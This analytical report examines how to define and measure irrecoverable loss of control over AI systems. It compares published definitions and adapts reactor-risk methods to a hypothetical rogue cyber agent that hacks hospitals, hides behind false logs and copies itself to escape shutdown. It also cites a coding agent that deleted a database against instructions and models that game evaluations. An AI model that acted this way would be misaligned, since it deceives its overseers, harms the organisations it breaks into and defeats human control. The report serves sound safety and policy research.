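# Operational definitions of irrecoverable loss of control over an AI system

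## What is being counted, and what published definitions leave open

Loss of control over an AI system means that certain people cannot make the system stop, change or stay within limits. Depending on the definition, those people may be the developer, the company that runs the system, a government, or anyone at all. Much of the worry about AI risk concerns lasting loss of control, such as a society never again being able to switch off or redirect a powerful system, rather than a firm losing control of a software agent for ten minutes. Analysts call the lasting kind irrecoverable, and some want to estimate its probability, much as engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail.

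An estimate of that kind needs an event that people can count. Two analysts working independently from a full account of what happened should agree on whether the event occurred and how often. "Irrecoverable" meets this standard only if the definition limits the time and resources available for recovery. Given a century and the world's entire output, people could probably undo almost any loss of control that left them alive, but they could undo hardly any in one minute with no money.

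An operational definition supplies the limit by stating what to observe and which rules turn the observations into a verdict, so that independent assessors reach the same one. For example, the description "the child has a fever" can be made operational by defining a fever as a reading of 38 °C or more on a thermometer under the child's tongue. Two nurses who disagree about whether the child seems feverish will still agree on the reading.

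### Halting, correcting, containing

Halting a system means stopping it from running. Correcting it means changing what it does or aims at, for example by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. Containing it means keeping its effects within set bounds while it runs, for example by cutting its network access or capping its spending.

People can have one of these powers without having another. An operator may be able to halt a system without knowing how to correct it, so the system misbehaves in the same way each time it is restarted. A sealed computer can contain a model that nobody knows how to correct. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, the developer can still correct the version on its own servers, but doing so does not halt the stolen copy.

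Published definitions differ in which human powers they count as control, and this difference often goes unstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, and mentions adjusting and halting the system. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024 refers only to containment. It defines loss of control as a system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected this definition and many others in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Suppose an AI system releases an engineered virus and its operator then switches the system off. The operator has control again under the report's description, but this is much less clear under the Action Plan's definition, because the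 impact is still spreading.

### Why a risk model stops before the harm

A risk model follows chains of events from an initial fault to an end state, the point at which it stops following a chain and counts it. People want to prevent deaths, but the number of deaths after a reactor accident depends on the wind, the evacuation and the size of the nearest town, and a model that runs all the way to the death toll takes in the uncertainty of each. Nuclear regulators therefore often choose an earlier end state. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a plant should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to nearby people's existing risk of prompt death or of fatal cancer. For many decisions, though, the commission's staff use substitute measures that are easier to compute, as *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains.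 The best known is the frequency of core damage, which stands in for the cancer goal.

Core damage is a state of the fuel so bad that the radioactive material it gives off could significantly affect public health if it escaped. "Significantly" is as vague as anything in the AI literature, so analysts need a more specific criterion to count these events. A major 1990 study of US plants tied core damage to the moment when the water falls to the top of the active fuel in a pressurised-water reactor, or to two feet above the bottom of the fuel in a boiling-water reactor. A gauge can show these levels, or a simulation can compute them. The water also reaches them before the harm occurs. In the Three Mile Island accident, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered, and it began to move on a large scale some 80 minutes after that.

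Even this definition requires one judgement. The 1990 analysts counted core damage only where nobody expected water to cover the fuel again imminently. The standard example of a countable end state therefore includes a forecast about recovery, which is the part that gauges cannot measure.

A good definition of the state has not produced a single count either. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, several authors estimated the frequency of severe reactor accidents by dividing the number of past accidents by the years that reactors had run. Siu and colleagues compared the results. One author counted 11 events in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Another counted only accidents in the highest class of the international severity scale and found four. A third included accidents up to two classes lower but treated the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event, and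 found three. They disagreed about how severe an accident had to be and about when to count multiple accidents as one. Anyone who counts losses of control over a model that runs in thousands of copies will also have to decide when to count multiple losses as one.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two views of loss of control. On the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, like core damage in a reactor. On the other, it is a harm in itself, whatever follows. Both views require a countable definition, because even if loss of control is the harm rather than a stand-in for it, people still need to know when it has occurred. The paper also cites authors who doubt that classic probabilistic methods, which were developed around component failures, can handle systems that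 contain AI at all. That is a serious objection to borrowing reactor engineers' calculations, but a weaker objection to borrowing their practice of defining the end state first, since a new method would also need a defined end state.

A better reason for caution is that definitions of end states can become outdated as technology changes. Ferrante (2026), in *WGRISK Technical Session*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, accepts that core damage frequency works well for today's light-water reactors but considers it a poor fit for some advanced designs. Ferrante also decides against basing a common measure on "large early release", the regulators' other proxy, partly because its definition varies and partly because it depends on what people do off the site. Ferrante instead proposes using a radiation dose at the plant's boundary over a set time, for instance 50 millisieverts.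 AI systems change faster than reactors do, so a definition that relies on how present systems run, such as the number of data centres able to host them, could be out of date within a few years.

### The published wording

No definition of AI loss of control yet comes with a way to measure it. Six texts show the range of definitions. Two are editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred experts help to prepare under Yoshua Bengio, and their wording differs. The third is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Two more are studies from research institutes, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025)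 and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The sixth is California's SB 53, a statute enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in full online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Text | Key wording | Open to two readings | Must the loss be irrecoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2025, as Stix and colleagues quote it | outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | "clear" | Yes, but with no limit stated |
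| Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues | regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | "extremely" | Yes, or very costly to reverse |
| EU Code, as Barrett and colleagues quote it | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "reliably", "or" | No |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI | "adequately" | No |
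| Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | operator "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes | "revert" | Not clearly; a separate warning scale marks where reversal ends |
| SB 53, AGORA | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | "loss of control" itself | No |

The two editions of the Safety Report use different tests for irrecoverable loss of control. The 2025 wording turns on whether there is a clear path to regaining control, which depends on what people know. The 2026 wording turns on whether recovery would be extremely costly, which depends on the world. Suppose engineers know they can stop a runaway system by shutting down every large data centre on a continent for a month. That case meets the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one, because the path is clear but extremely expensive. If a simple, cheap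 fix exists but nobody has found it, the case meets only the 2025 definition. Stix and colleagues had already complained that the 2025 wording left open whether it covered a very costly but possible recovery. The 2026 chapter settles that point, but the glossary in the same volume keeps "no clear path to regaining control", so a reader can take either definition from one report. The chapter also gives no figure for "extremely", so readers could set the threshold several orders of magnitude apart.

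The EU wording has a different problem, because the word "reliably" lets it cover incidents in which control is easily regained. Stix and colleagues tested it on a real incident, in which an AI coding agent wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They judged that the case meets the EU wording, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not meet the Safety Report's 2025 wording, because regaining control was simple, and it would not meet the 2026 wording for the same reason. On this reading of the EU wording, losses of control are already happening. Stix and colleagues mention a system that cheats to get a high score on a test as another candidate. A risk analyst who adopted the EU wording as an end state would count many events of little consequence and would learn almost nothing from the total about the rare event at issue. A broad definition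 is still reasonable for the purpose of the Code's drafters, who were naming a category of risk for companies to assess and reduce.

Whether the wiped database counts also depends on the word "or" in the EU wording. Stix and colleagues treat the loss of any one power as enough, but ordinary English often supports the opposite reading. Someone who has lost the ability to read or write, for example, can do neither. If the EU wording covers only cases in which people have lost all three powers, to direct, modify and shut down the model, the database falls outside it too, and Apollo's contrast between the documents largely disappears. Barrett and colleagues quote the full entry, which goes on to list possible causes, including deception and self-replication, but the list doesn't settle which reading is right. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework now uses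 similar wording to cover models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 avoids the ambiguity by listing alternatives, any one of which is enough. One of them is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include much ordinary software failure.

RAND's definition uses the word "adequately" without specifying adequate for what. Somani and colleagues narrow the definition slightly by tying the failure of oversight to consequences that are unintended and "potentially catastrophic", but the word "potentially" allows most of the excluded cases back in. They acknowledge this gap, finding no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition with criteria for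 detection.

The Institute for Security and Technology's definition is unclear about what the operator has to revert. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write of reverting undesired outcomes in their summary, but of reverting the system to a previous safe state in their introduction. If the operator can restart the coding agent safely but has no backup of the data, only the system can be reverted, and the two versions lead to opposite conclusions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels, with a line where loss of control has gone "beyond reversible intervention", meaning that nobody can restore the system to a safe state without destructive measures. This is the closest their study comes to a criterion of irrecoverability, but it has the odd result that a system lies beyond the line even if people can still stop it, when they can do so only by wrecking the machines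 it runs on.

SB 53 is the only one of the six with the force of law. It does not define loss of control, though it is precise about nearly everything else. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Without a definition, an assessor who establishes that someone was hurt has no rule for deciding whether the cause was a loss of control or an ordinary malfunction. This category also depends on injury rather than on whether anyone regained control, so it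 includes a five-second lapse that injures one person but excludes a permanent escape that has not yet injured anyone.

From January 2027, a California agency must publish an annual aggregate report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state will then be compiling official information on loss of control, a term with no legal definition. A second agency must review some of the statute's definitions each year, considering whether outsiders can verify them, but only those that set who and what the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier draft came closer to an observable criterion. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted law's list of required disclosures does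 not include this.

### Five tests for a definition

The first requirement of a definition is that assessors agree on how to apply it, because otherwise it can't produce a count. To test this, researchers can give the same written cases to people who cannot confer and compare their verdicts. "No clear path" would probably produce poor agreement. A water level produces good agreement, except on the clause about what anyone expects to happen next.

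An analyst must also be able to estimate how likely the event is before it has happened. Reactor engineers can work out how often pumps fail and how the water level changes when they do. A definition of irrecoverable loss of control needs similarly measurable parts, such as how long it takes to find every copy of a model or the share of shutdown drills that succeed. A definition based on a future system's intentions gives the analyst little to measure.

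The event should also predict serious harm. Siu and colleagues call core damage an important precursor to releases that could affect the public, which justifies counting it in place of deaths. As Apollo reads it, the EU wording is too weakly linked to serious harm, because most of the cases it covers cause minor harm that can be undone. SB 53 includes the injury in its definition, so the event records harm that has already happened instead of predicting it.

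A definition should be hard to game. Developers have reasons to report few events, and campaigners may have reasons to report many. The phrase "no clear path" makes it easy for developers to avoid reporting an event, because they can cite a recovery plan that nobody has tried as the path. AI systems can also make the evidence less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests and have become better at finding loopholes in their evaluations. A verdict based on how a model behaves when it can tell that someone is checking therefore deserves less trust than one based on, for example, whether a data centre lost power when an engineer threw the switch.

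Finally, the verdict has to come while people can still act on it. Ferrante argues for preventive measures in reactors because they flag an accident before anything leaves the site, while operators can still act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that for AI at the critical levels of risk, the time between detecting a problem and intervening may be too short for containment. This test is in tension with the first, because the surest way to establish that nobody can regain control is to wait and see whether anybody does. A verdict reached after ten years would be of no use to anyone who had to decide in the first week.

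## Choices to fix before setting any limit

Suppose a definition counts a loss of control as irrecoverable when nobody regains control within 30 days. This doesn't specify who has to regain control, over what, or when the 30 days start. Two assessors who accept the same limit can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a scenario that shows how much these choices matter. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented data-centre capacity. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new login credentials as it goes, so nobody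 has a full list of what it can reach. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

### Whose ability counts

The developer of the original model cannot stop this agent. Its licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines that run it. The operator of the data centre could switch those machines off. If the agent runs nowhere else, control is lost under a definition that counts only the developer's control, but not under one that counts anyone's.

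Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then attain them reliably. The goals must also require some action. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. In one of their examples, a delivery company's driver steals a truck and its cargo, so the driver is in control but the company has lost control of the delivery. A level is a goal's place in a hierarchy. If the truck merely breaks down, the company can send another one, so it has lost control of a truck but not of the delivery.

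Chin and colleagues' definition of losing control is much too broad to serve as an end state. They accept that it covers people missing a train, and that AI can cause such losses without gaining control of anything itself. But an analyst can still follow them in specifying who lost control of which goal, since "control was lost" is incomplete without both. In a risk model, the goal can be as narrow as keeping one agent off other people's computers.

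"Humanity" is a poor choice for the "who". As Chin and colleagues point out, humanity has no defined seat of authority, so an assessor would not know whose attempts to look at. A list of specific parties works better, such as the developer, the firm that deploys the system, the data-centre operators, the network companies and the courts. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Congressman Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, takes this approach by requiring certain entities, which his office calls "covered developers", to maintain the technical ability to shut systems down. In the Brown scenario, the assessment would then depend heavily on whether a firm that only fine-tunes a licensed model counts as a developer.

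If the people on the list have to act together, the definition should say whether a failure to agree counts as an inability. Chin and colleagues would count it, since they treat a deadlocked government as having lost control in the area of the deadlock. This matters in practice because Colgan and colleagues include slow agreement among the ways early responses to a rogue system could fail.

The definition also needs a rule for automatic responses. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If such a procedure stops an agent before anyone has noticed a problem, it seems fair to credit the people who installed it with stopping the agent, provided they can still override the procedure.

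### Which system, and which copies

"The system" in the Brown scenario could mean the licensed base model, the fine-tuned agent, or the copy of the agent in one particular data centre. The base model is too broad, because other customers may be using it without trouble. The single copy is too narrow, because an assessor would record a recovery when the operator switched that copy off, even if the agent was already running elsewhere.

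Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that getting a court order to disconnect a data centre could take long enough for an agent to copy itself.

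It is better to identify the system by descent, so that it includes the agent, every copy of it, and any system that those copies build. Matching weights alone would miss a successor that the agent had trained, since its weights would differ. Under the descent rule, all copies of an agent belong to one event, while two firms that separately lose control of their own versions of the same base model produce two events. The definition still has to specify how many of the copies people must regain control of, which is a question about partial control.

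### Which function

Switching off the machines would halt the agent, but its credentials would remain valid at hundreds of organisations. Cutting the data centre's network connection would contain the agent while it kept running. Only the switch-off would count as a recovery under a definition that requires halting, but either action could count under one that requires containment, because a halted agent doesn't reach anybody's computers. Containment suits this scenario better because the hospitals need the agent out of their systems, even if it keeps running elsewhere. The definition can make containment observable by requiring that no copy of the agent exchanges data with any computer outside a listed set of facilities.

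Some definitions are based on a function that is harder to use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. But people can control a system they can't predict. The programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, yet they can close the program whenever they like. The paper argues that nobody can fully predict a system with some autonomy, and so nobody can fully control it. On that reading, people lose some control whenever they deploy an agent, so an analyst has no distinct event to count.

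Defining loss of control by loss of oversight has a similar problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that some definitions refer to systems operating beyond human oversight instead of beyond human control. In the Brown scenario, the false logs deprive the firm of oversight, but the off switch still works. Losing oversight of a system is a good reason to worry about it, but a definition that names oversight as the lost function would count every broken monitor as a loss of control.

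Congressman Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, in his office's words. Engineers could test these functions in a drill. A definition could name any one of them. If it names all three, it should say whether losing one is enough to meet it, to avoid repeating the ambiguity of the EU wording.

### When the clock starts

In the Brown scenario, several weeks pass between the agent's first break-in and anyone noticing. If a 14-day limit started at the first break-in, it would expire before anyone had responded, and the loss of control would count as irrecoverable even if a single phone call could have ended the episode on day 15. If the limit started when someone noticed, responders would have the full 14 days. But a loss that nobody noticed would then never count as irrecoverable, and a developer could keep its count of irrecoverable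 losses low by monitoring less carefully.

Starting the clock at the alarm is still the better choice, because assessors can date an alarm from records but may never establish when control was lost. SB 53's reporting deadline also runs from discovery. To limit gaming, the definition can treat as the alarm the first report from anyone, inside or outside the company, that the system is acting beyond its limits, provided the report later proves correct. An email from a hospital's IT department would be enough. The named people shouldn't have to agree that there is an emergency, because otherwise the slowest of them would decide when the clock starts. Investigators can record the date of the loss separately if they can work it out, so that the delay in noticing stays in the data.

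### What counts as success, and for how long

A definition needs a holding period before it counts control as regained, for instance 30 days in which no copy of the agent acts outside the permitted facilities. Suppose the data-centre operator switches the agent off on day 3 and a copy starts up in another country on day 5. Few people would say that anyone had regained control on day 3. If the recovery lasts for the full holding period, assessors date it to the first day of that period. If a copy reappears on day 20, the recovery is void and the original clock keeps running. If the clock restarted instead, an agent that came back every few weeks would be recorded as a long series of recoveries and never as an irrecoverable loss.

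A longer holding period makes the verdict more reliable but delays it. If the definition required that the agent never return, no assessor could ever confirm a recovery.

An agent might also stop without anyone intervening, for example because the firm's prepaid computing credit runs out. Chin and colleagues' definition does not count an outcome as evidence of control if it would have happened without action or happened only by chance. An assessor using this definition would record a recovery only if the named people could also keep the agent from starting again. The difference may not matter to the hospitals, but counting lucky stops as recoveries would mislead an analyst who wants to know how well people can recover from such events.

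### What probability, and the two forms of definition

Under an outcome definition, assessors wait until the time limit has passed and then check whether people regained control, so they need no probability. A prognosis definition counts a loss of control as irrecoverable once the chance of regaining control falls below a stated level, p. Medicine uses both kinds of measure. A hospital can count the patients who died within a year of diagnosis, or those whom doctors judged to have less than a 5% chance of surviving the year.

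The outcome form makes it easier for assessors to agree, while the prognosis form allows an earlier verdict but relies on an estimate. The 2025 Safety Report's "no clear path to regaining control" is a prognosis with no number attached. Chin and colleagues' account of control is also forward-looking, because someone with a high chance of attaining a goal is in control of it even if they later miss it. They leave the meaning of "reliably" to the context, but note that people can quantify it, as engineers do when they require equipment to work 95% of the time.

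With p at 0.05, "irrecoverable" applies only to nearly hopeless cases, which is close to its ordinary meaning. With p at 0.95, it applies as soon as the chance of failure exceeds one in twenty. Emergency planners may want to know when that happens, but "at risk" would be a better term. Even with p at 0.05, people will occasionally regain control after a loss is classed as irrecoverable. These cases still count, because the definition requires only that the chance of recovery fell below p.

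All of these choices, together with limits on time and cost, fit into one template:

Control is irrecoverable at time t if the best response available to the named people has a probability below p of restoring the named function within time T and cost B.

The best response is the one with the highest chance of success within the limits, and it can be a series of steps. "Available" means that the named people know of the response and can carry it out at time t, so even an easy fix does not count if nobody has discovered it. T runs from the alarm, even when the assessment comes later. Dropping B from the template leaves a time-bounded definition, and dropping T leaves a resource-bounded one. The outcome form replaces the clause about probability with the statement that the named people did not restore the function within the limits.

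The template can also be stated using the non-recovery probability, N, the chance that the best available response fails to restore the function within T and B. Control is irrecoverable when N is greater than 1 − p, so if p is 0.05, N must be greater than 0.95.

### The four-response case

Definitions are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same numbers. The four-response case adapts the Brown scenario and the "escalation ladder" that Colgan and colleagues set out alongside it. The ladder has six rungs: the developer or deployer detects the problem; the developer or cloud provider cuts network access and revokes credentials; the developer shuts down the model; the data-centre operator shuts down the facility; network companies and others are compelled to disconnect it; and a utility, grid operator or government cuts the power. Cutting the power comes last because it is the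 least precise and most expensive option.

The case uses the four middle rungs. It leaves out detection because detection supplies the alarm, and it leaves out cutting the power because Colgan and colleagues consider that a weak backstop at best, for legal and physical reasons that matter most when someone contests a shutdown. The named people are everyone who acts on those four rungs, including the courts. The system is the agent and all its descendants, the function is containment, time is measured from the alarm, and a recovery must hold for 30 days. Revoking credentials and shutting down the model both fail in the original scenario, but here each has some chance of working.

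Every number in the table is invented. The responses run in order, and each chance of success assumes that the earlier responses have failed.

| Response | Time from alarm | Cost of this response | Total spent so far | Chance of success | Chance that control is still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking access | 6 hours | $1 million | $1 million | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Shutdown by developer or deployer | 2 days | $10 million | $11 million | 0.30 | 0.49 |
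| Court-ordered facility shutdowns | 14 days | $300 million | $311 million | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| Wide network disconnection | 60 days | $50 billion | $50.311 billion | 0.60 | 0.098 |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of failure. Revoking access fails with probability 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The developer's or deployer's shutdown then fails in 70% of those cases, which leaves 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The facility shutdowns fail in half of the remaining cases, which leaves 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.245, and the network disconnection fails in 40% of those, which leaves 0.245 × 0.40 = 0.098. So the agent is still out of control after 60 days in about one case in ten.

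Multiplying the chances is valid only because each one already takes the earlier failures into account. An agent that has survived having its access revoked probably has credentials nobody knows about, which also makes it harder to shut down. Colgan and colleagues stress that such failures are not independent, because a capable system can cause them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. Suppose a developer's shutdown works 60% of the time against rogue agents in general, but only 30% of the time against those that have survived the first response. An analyst who used the general figure would put the chance of continued loss after two days at 0.28 instead of 0.49.

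The same numbers show how a prognosis changes as responses fail. If the limits allow all four responses, the chance of eventually regaining control is 1 − 0.098 = 0.902 at the alarm and 1 − 0.098/0.70 = 0.86 once revoking access has failed. It falls to 0.80 after the developer or deployer fails to shut the agent down, and to 0.60 after the facility shutdowns fail. With p at 0.75, control therefore becomes irrecoverable on day 14, even though people will probably regain it by day 60. With p at 0.05, it becomes irrecoverable only when the network disconnection fails on day 60. An outcome definition with a 60-day limit would produce the same classification on the same day, so the stricter threshold provides no early warning in this case.

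## Time limits: control not regained within a stated period

A time-bounded definition depends on one measured quantity, R, which is the time from the alarm to the start of a recovery that lasts for the whole holding period. The loss of control counts as irrecoverable if R is greater than the limit T. If nobody ever regains control, R is infinite, so the loss counts as irrecoverable whatever the limit.

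The probability that control is not regained within time T is N(T) = P(R > T), the non-recovery probability without a cost limit. Plotting N(T) against T gives a non-recovery curve. The curve starts at 1, because nobody has regained control at the moment of the alarm, and can then only fall or stay level. Its height at 30 days is the probability for a 30-day limit.

### "Irreversible on a given time scale"

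Climate scientists already attach a time limit to the word "irreversible". In *Annex I* (2023), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, calls a changed state irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural processes would take substantially longer than the period of interest to undo it. The same change can therefore be irreversible over a century and reversible over a hundred thousand years.

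An earlier IPCC definition, which appears in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the changed state. This removes the need to choose T, but it would work badly for AI. If an agent escaped in one minute, the limit would be about one minute, and almost every loss of control would count as irrecoverable.

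Even the newer wording needs some adjustment for AI. It considers only natural recovery, whereas people regain control of an AI system by acting, and "substantially longer" leaves a margin for judgement that R > T removes. Its practice of naming the time scale is worth copying. Many environmental researchers don't name one. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* reports that 74.7% of the articles that used these terms substantively gave no explicit definition.

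### Curves for restoring power to reactors

For decades, nuclear risk analysts have drawn non-recovery curves, which show how likely grid power is to still be out after a given number of hours. A nuclear plant runs its safety equipment on grid power, with emergency diesel generators as backup. If both fail, operators must cool the reactor with equipment that needs no mains power. The batteries that support this equipment run down, so analysts need to know how long an outage is likely to last. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) estimated the curve from US outages between 1986 and 2004. Johnson and Ma's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (2024) used data up to 2023.

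They sort the outages by cause, since a hurricane keeps the power off for longer than a faulty relay does. For each cause they fit a lognormal distribution, which suits data in which most outages end quickly and a few drag on. This involves taking the natural logarithm of every recovery time, then calculating the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of those logarithms. The curve is

N(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

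where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most x. For failures in the wider grid, with time in hours, Johnson and Ma's μ is 0.35 and their σ is 1.36. The logarithm of 24 is 3.18, so the value in the brackets is (3.18 − 0.35)/1.36 = 2.08, and N(24) is 0.019. For outages due to severe weather, μ is 1.83 and σ is 1.99, which makes N(24) 0.248. About one weather-related outage in four lasts more than a day, against one grid failure in about fifty.

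Twenty-four hours is the usual "mission time" in these models, meaning the period over which safety functions must keep working. A 2019 report from the Finnish research centre VTT describes it as the typical assumption for most safety functions in assessments that stop at core damage, and a handbook from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same figure. The analysis ends at 24 hours, but this does not imply that an outage of 25 hours is permanent.

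Analysts multiply the curve by the frequency of outages to estimate how often long outages occur. Johnson and Ma estimate about 7.4 weather-related outages per thousand years of reactor operation. Multiplying by 0.248 gives about 1.8 outages longer than a day per thousand reactor-years. An AI risk model could similarly multiply the expected number of losses of control per year by N(T).

This product is a better figure to publish than N(T) alone, because N(T) depends on how many trivial cases the analyst includes. If there are ten serious losses a year, each with a 0.245 chance of lasting more than 30 days, the expected number of irrecoverable losses is 2.45 a year. Adding 90 minor losses that all end within minutes lowers N(30 days) to 0.0245, but the expected number is still 2.45. Reactor analysts have faced a similar problem with short outages. An earlier study left outages under two minutes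 out of its curves, while the 2005 study included them and called the two-minute cutoff arbitrary.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

The long end of a curve usually rests on very few cases. Johnson and Ma had 17 grid failures. At a probability of 0.019, the expected number of outages longer than 24 hours in a sample of that size is only about a third of one, so the estimate comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. Iman and Hora (1988) compared four shapes on 63 outages, and the 2005 study compared the lognormal with the Weibull distribution and found that the lognormal fitted better in almost all cases. But two shapes can give very similar probabilities for the first few hours and very different ones for the rare long outages.

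The choice of data also affects the estimates. In the 2005 study, the chance that a weather-related outage lasted more than 24 hours was 0.114, less than half of Johnson and Ma's figure. For grid failures it was 0.0034, less than a fifth of theirs. Johnson and Ma found no significant trend in recovery times for either cause between 1997 and 2023, so much of the difference probably reflects which outages went into each fit. They wanted to use only the latest 15 years, but those data did not fit a lognormal curve, so they went back to 1997. In the 2005 study, a single event, the August 2003 blackout that cut off nine US plants, raised the average length of a grid failure from 0.7 hours to 2.4.

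Most of the recovery times are estimates. Staff sometimes leave the diesel generators running after the grid supply returns because they have more urgent work, so the 2005 study used the time when they could have reconnected the plant. The records gave that time with certainty for only 35 of 122 outages, and the analysts estimated nearly all the rest by adding a standard allowance of 5 to 15 minutes. Doubling the allowances raised the chance of an outage lasting over two hours only from 0.37 to 0.40. Investigators of an AI incident would probably have to estimate some dates too, and they could test their estimates in the same way.

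A more serious difficulty in applying this method to AI is that a lognormal curve always falls towards zero. It assumes that every outage ends eventually, which is reasonable for power lines, but people who worry about irrecoverable loss of control are worried about cases that never end. A curve for AI should allow for them:

N(t) = q + (1 − q)S(t).

Here q is the share of losses that people never reverse, and S(t) is an ordinary non-recovery curve for the others. Analysts can learn a lot about S from short incidents but almost nothing about q, so an analyst who fits a lognormal curve to a few hundred brief incidents has in effect assumed that q is zero.

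### The four-response case and the late alarm

In the four-response case, the curve comes from the planned responses instead of past data. It drops in steps at 6 hours, 2 days, 14 days and 60 days, as each response takes effect. The probability is therefore 0.49 for a limit of 7 days, 0.245 for 30 days and 0.098 for 90 days.

Limits of 15 and 59 days give the same result, but moving the limit from 13 to 15 days halves it. It is best to set the limit, T, well away from any value at which the result changes sharply. With a limit of 15 days, a court taking two days longer than expected could cause a recovery to be classified as an irrecoverable loss.

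All these figures measure time from the alarm. If time is instead measured from the loss of control, and the alarm comes 20 days later, a 30-day limit leaves the responders only 10 days. They have time to revoke access and attempt a shutdown by the developer or deployer, but not to obtain court-ordered facility shutdowns, so the probability rises from 0.245 to 0.49.

| Limit T | Clock starts at the alarm | Clock starts at the loss, alarm 20 days later |
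|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.49 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| 90 days | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The 7-day limit expires before anyone knows there is a problem, so the event is certain. The 90-day limit leaves 70 days after the alarm, which is enough for all four responses. The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent is no harder to stop after 20 days unobserved, and an agent that had spent those days copying itself would be harder to stop.

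Reactor engineers can start the clock at the beginning of a power outage because operators notice it immediately. With AI, people may notice a loss of control only later, so time since the alarm measures how well they respond, while time since the loss measures how long everyone else was exposed. To measure exposure, an analyst can add the delay in noticing, D, and calculate the chance that D + R exceeds T. If people notice half of all losses immediately and the other half after 20 days, the 30-day figure is 0.5 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.37. Counting from the alarm gives 0.245, so a published probability that omits the starting point could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in this example.

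### Choosing T

T can be set to the time the system would need to spread out of reach or do serious harm. Reactor safety has a precedent. A 1988 US rule requires plants to be able to keep the core cool through a blackout of a specified length, and the chance that matters most is that the power stays off for longer than that. A limit chosen this way makes the count a good predictor of harm. However, the limit would differ between systems and would probably shrink as systems improved, so counts from different years would not be comparable. It might also be too short to be informative. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. With a limit of one hour, the probability of not regaining control in the four-response case is 1, even if every response is certain to work, because the quickest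 takes six hours.

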